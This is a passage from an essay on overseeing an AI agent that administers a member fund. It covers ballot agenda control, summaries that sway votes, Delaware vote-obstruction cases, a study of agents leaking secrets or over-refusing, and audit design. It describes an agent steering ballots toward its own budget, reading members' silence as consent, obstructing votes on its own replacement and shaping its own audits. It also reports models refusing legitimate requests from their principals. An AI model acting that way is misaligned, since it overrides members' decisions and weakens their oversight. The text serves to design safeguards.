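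Someone also has to take the trouble to propose the rival. Cutting the budget from $79,000 to $50,000 saves 29 cents per unit, so a member with 1,000 units saves $290, which is poor pay for two days of drafting and campaigning. Lupia (1992) includes the cost of proposing in a model of ballot measures, where voters are unsure what the drafter wants but can learn from credible endorsements. The fund could reduce the work by letting holders of 1 percent of the units add an option and requiring the agent to put it into proper form for free. It could also let known members print a short recommendation beside the option to guide voters.

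An agent that drafts every ballot has a further advantage when a proposal divides money among groups. Suppose three equal blocs each receive $30,000 from the surplus, and the agent wants the money for its own project.

| | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Agent's project | Votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 | |
| First ballot | $35,000 | $35,000 | $0 | $20,000 | A and B |
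| Second ballot | $40,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $45,000 | A and C |
| Third ballot | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $75,000 | B and C |

Each proposal wins two-thirds of the vote, and at the end every bloc is worse off than at the start. These blocs are shortsighted, but foresight would not necessarily protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that a lone drafter who can keep making proposals gets its favorite outcome even from voters who look ahead, whatever the starting point. The result requires a choice with enough dimensions, such as how to divide money. It doesn't apply to a single number, such as the size of the budget, because once the budget reaches the median member's favorite, no majority will agree to move it. So members most need the right to propose alternatives when the agent's proposal has many parts, which is also when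 alternatives are hardest to draft.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

An agent can also get the outcome it prefers without a vote. Suppose members' preferred limits on riskier assets are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent of the surplus, everyone votes, and changing the limit takes 60 percent of the votes.

If the limit is 30, about 70 percent of the votes would go to a small increase, so that limit won't last. If it is 70, the same share would go to a small cut. But at 55, 55 percent want less and 45 percent want more, and neither side can win. Any limit between 40 and 60 survives. With a required share of *t*, the range runs from 100 × (1 − *t*) to 100 × *t*, so a two-thirds rule protects any limit from about 33 to 67.

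In Ferejohn and Weingast's model, the legislature won't overturn any reading a court chooses inside a range like this. Suppose the best reading of the members' resolution is a limit of 42, but the agent likes risk and chooses 58. Then 58 percent of the votes would favor a lower limit, but the agent's choice would still stand.

The members would be just as silent at 42, so the agent can learn almost nothing from their silence about which limit they prefer. Taking silence for consent could do real damage. If the agent raised the limit by three points each quarter and counted every silent quarter as approval, it would go from 42 to 60 in a year and a half, becoming more confident even as opposition grew.

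Under simple majority rule the range shrinks to a single point, 50, but only if somebody always organizes a vote. Low turnout widens the range where the rules require a share of all units. With 30 percent turnout, no proposal could win 60 percent of all units, so every limit would survive.

The fund can remove most of this freedom by letting a simple majority replace the agent's reading of an unclear word. The 60 percent rule exists to protect what the members adopted, which doesn't include the agent's guesses. The agent should also list its important readings on the quarterly ballot and ask whether members want each one higher, lower or unchanged. A 58 percent vote for "lower" would then be enough to lower the reading.

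The fund could instead let each reading expire after a year unless the members renew it. This works only if members can tolerate what happens when a reading expires. If expiry left the agent unable to invest at all, members might renew a limit they disliked to avoid that. Romer and Rosenthal gave the same warning about plans to make government programs justify their budgets from zero.

### What a summary can change

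Many members will read the agent's summary of a proposal instead of the proposal. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four publicly debated topics. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasized benefits or harms, and others had none. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its position. The size of the effect varied with their familiarity with the topic and trust in AI. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of where AI summaries appear, found that people also moved their product ratings toward the summary.

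Both studies measured answers given soon after reading, and neither involved a vote. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a longer field experiment.

These findings don't have to conflict. People have usually held their political views for years, while a fund's members may first hear of a dollar token from the agent's summary and vote that evening. A summary therefore probably influences voters more in a fund than in a national election, although nobody seems to have measured this. Even a small effect could change the result of a close vote. Compound's vote on the Golden Boys' grant would have gone the other way if holders of less than 2 percent of the votes cast had switched sides. AI delegates may make the problem worse, since Hall showed that misleading text can reverse a delegate's recommendation, and a thousand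 delegates might all read the same summary.

The agent could measure its own influence by running an informal poll before the binding vote. It would show a randomly chosen half of the members one summary and the other half a second summary that the proposal's opponents had approved. If 61 percent of the first group and 48 percent of the second supported the proposal, the wording would be strongly influencing the members' answers. The agent should then show all the members both versions. Similar results in the two groups would be some reassurance, though both summaries might omit the same fact.

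### Managers who obstruct a vote

Company law has a rule for managers who go further and interfere with the vote itself. In December 1987 Blasius Industries, which owned 9.1 percent of the mining company Atlas, asked the other shareholders to enlarge the board from seven seats to fifteen, the maximum, and elect eight new directors. The next day, the board added two seats and filled them itself. That left room for only six more, so the shareholders could no longer elect a majority of the board.

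Chancellor Allen (1988), in *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation*, found that the directors had acted in good faith. Blasius wanted Atlas to borrow heavily and pay the money out to shareholders, and the directors reasonably feared that this would ruin the company. Allen canceled their move anyway. He reasoned that when a board acts mainly to block a vote, the dispute is about whether the principal or the agent has authority, and a court can't leave that question to the agent, however honest and competent it is. The board needed a "compelling justification". Its belief that it knew better than the shareholders did not count as one, especially since it had time to explain its objections to them. (Blasius lost the vote narrowly in the end.)

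Allen declined to forbid all such interference, because he could not foresee every case. Chief Justice Seitz (2023), in *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.*, restated the rule for the Delaware Supreme Court after judges had found the "compelling" standard hard to apply. The board has to prove two things:

- It faced a real threat to an important corporate interest, and its motives were proper and not selfish.
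- Its response was reasonable, went no further than necessary, and neither took away the shareholders' vote nor coerced them.

The board won that case. Marion Coster and Steven Schwat each owned half of UIP, a real estate company, and could not agree on directors. Coster asked a court to appoint a custodian with broad powers. The board then sold a one-third stake to a longtime employee, which broke the deadlock and cut her share from a half to a third. The court accepted that appointing a custodian could have allowed UIP's business partners to cancel contracts the company depended on. It also noted that Coster could still win votes by joining with either of the other two owners, though this is less reassuring than it sounds because the employee had bought his stake from a board on which he and Schwat both sat.

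Seitz also reviews cases about timing, which matter more for an agent that runs the voting. Delaware judges stopped a board from postponing a meeting after it learned just beforehand that it might lose. They faulted another board for delaying the count while managers collected more votes. But they allowed a committee to postpone a merger vote, because shareholders got more time to consider the offer and could still reject it.

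The same test applies to the fund's agent. The agent may tell members that a proposal is a mistake, but it may not close the voting early because its preferred side is ahead. The seven-day hold on suspicious payments could pass the test, because the members adopted it in advance, it is short, and other people decide what happens next. The agent should have no such power over a resolution to replace it or reduce its authority, because its motives are always in doubt there. An officer should draft the ballot, set the date and count the votes for those resolutions.

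### Whether models stay loyal

All this would matter less if AI models reliably put their principal first. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models in conversations where an agent represents one party and talks to another. In one example, the agent sells a used car for an owner who asks $15,000 and would accept $12,000. The buyer, played by another AI model, tries to learn the owner's lowest price or invents a deadline.

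The main comparison used 36 such tasks, each with three versions of the agent's instructions, all repeated five times. An agent failed if it revealed a secret, gave in to pressure, or hinted that its principal was desperate. It also failed if it refused a legitimate request, such as summarizing the principal's own notes, so it could not pass by refusing everything.

| Models | Failure rate | Revealed a secret | Refused a legitimate request |
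|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, including Claude Opus and Sonnet | 5.5 to 19.5% | 12% | 14% |
| GLM-4.6 | 46% | Not pooled | Not pooled |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B | 53.6 to 75.3% | 3% | 67% |

So the models with the worst scores failed mostly by refusing to help, not by betraying anyone. Only seven of the nine better models were tested on a set of new tasks, where they revealed secrets in 18 percent of conversations.

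Li and Shi also wrote seven rules for the agent, such as treating the other party as a stranger whose urgency may be a tactic. In a single run, the rules cut one model's failure rate from 25 to 12 percent but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44 to 76 percent because it refused even more. Claude Sonnet's rate hardly changed. The rules also led agents to mistake their own principal for the adversary. In 12 conversations designed to provoke this error, the agent refused the principal's request 9 times. Labeling each message with the kind of person who would read the reply reduced the refusals to 3. Neither rules nor further training produced a model with both few leaks and few refusals.

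The other party was always an AI model, and Li and Shi expect people to be harder to resist. Stronger models have also appeared since. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for customers.)

The results apply best to the fund's dealings with outsiders, such as the developer who wants the warehouse, and poorly to its dealings with members, because each task in the experiment has a single principal who can message the agent at any time. Suppose the fund would accept $900,000 for the warehouse, and a member asks the agent for that figure. If the agent treats her as the principal, the developer can learn the figure by buying one unit and asking. If it treats her as a stranger, it may refuse to show her accounts she has a right to see. A label for members would help, but the fund would have to specify what members may know. The experiment also didn't test whether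 an agent drafts a fair ballot when its own budget is at stake, so even a perfect score would not show that the agent could be trusted to do this.

### Audits and complaints

Someone therefore has to check the agent. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With a "fire alarm", it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and ways to challenge decisions, and steps in when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms, because other people spend most of the time and money, and complaints direct attention to what voters care about. So a Congress that holds few hearings may still be supervising its agencies.

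For the fund, regular audits are the patrols and members' complaints are the alarms. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 decisions in a quarter and 20 of them are bad. An auditor who checks 100 at random has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one bad decision. If only one is bad, the chance is 5 percent. But if that decision was to throw out a member's goods, the member would complain.

Complaints work badly against the agent's power over ballots. When the agent leaves out an option that most members would have chosen, nobody receives a bill or loses any goods, and members may never learn that the option existed. Audits have to cover this, and they need records that the agent makes at the time:

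- every option it considered for the ballot, and why it dropped any
- each draft of a summary, with the instructions and the version of the model that produced it
- the dates it considered for a vote, and its forecast for each
- its readings of unclear resolutions, including those nobody questioned.

The auditor should look for patterns as well as single errors. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent whose log records how it evaluated suppliers, each step of its negotiations, and what humans told it. Three months of entries might show that the agent repeatedly came close to revealing confidential information or accepted unusually narrow margins, although no single deal looked alarming. In the fund, an auditor might notice that the agent's summaries are always slightly more favorable to proposals that enlarge its budget.

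Complaints need different records. An affected member should get a notice, before the decision takes effect if possible, that states in plain language what the agent decided, which resolution it relied on, how to object, and the deadline for objecting. The agent should keep the evidence for that decision in a form it can show the member without revealing other members' secrets. It should also log every complaint and its outcome, so that the auditor can check whether the agent ignored any.

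A complaint is useful only if someone has to act on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act lets citizens complain to the authorities but gives them no right to sue under it. The fund could do better by letting a member take an unanswered complaint to the arbitrator after two weeks. To discourage members from objecting to everything, the arbitrator could charge a small fee and refund it for any complaint that had a reasonable basis.

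The agent can also learn to work around either kind of supervision. In the lecture slides *The Bureaucracy*, Magazinnik summarizes Rachel Potter's objection that McCubbins and Schwartz treat agencies as too passive. Potter argues that agencies respond to the procedures they face, move first, and sometimes choose rules that constrain them in ways that suit them. An AI agent that writes the complaint form or selects the decisions for audit would have the same opportunity to shape its own supervision. The auditor should therefore draw the sample, and the agent should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them.

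The auditor also shouldn't depend on the agent or its operator. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which proposes audit units inside government agencies that use AI, warns that such auditors may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. It therefore also proposes outside reviewers and would have the systems with the greatest impact reviewed most closely. A fund with 1,000 members can't afford several layers of review, but it can elect an auditor and set the auditor's pay on a ballot that the agent does not draft.
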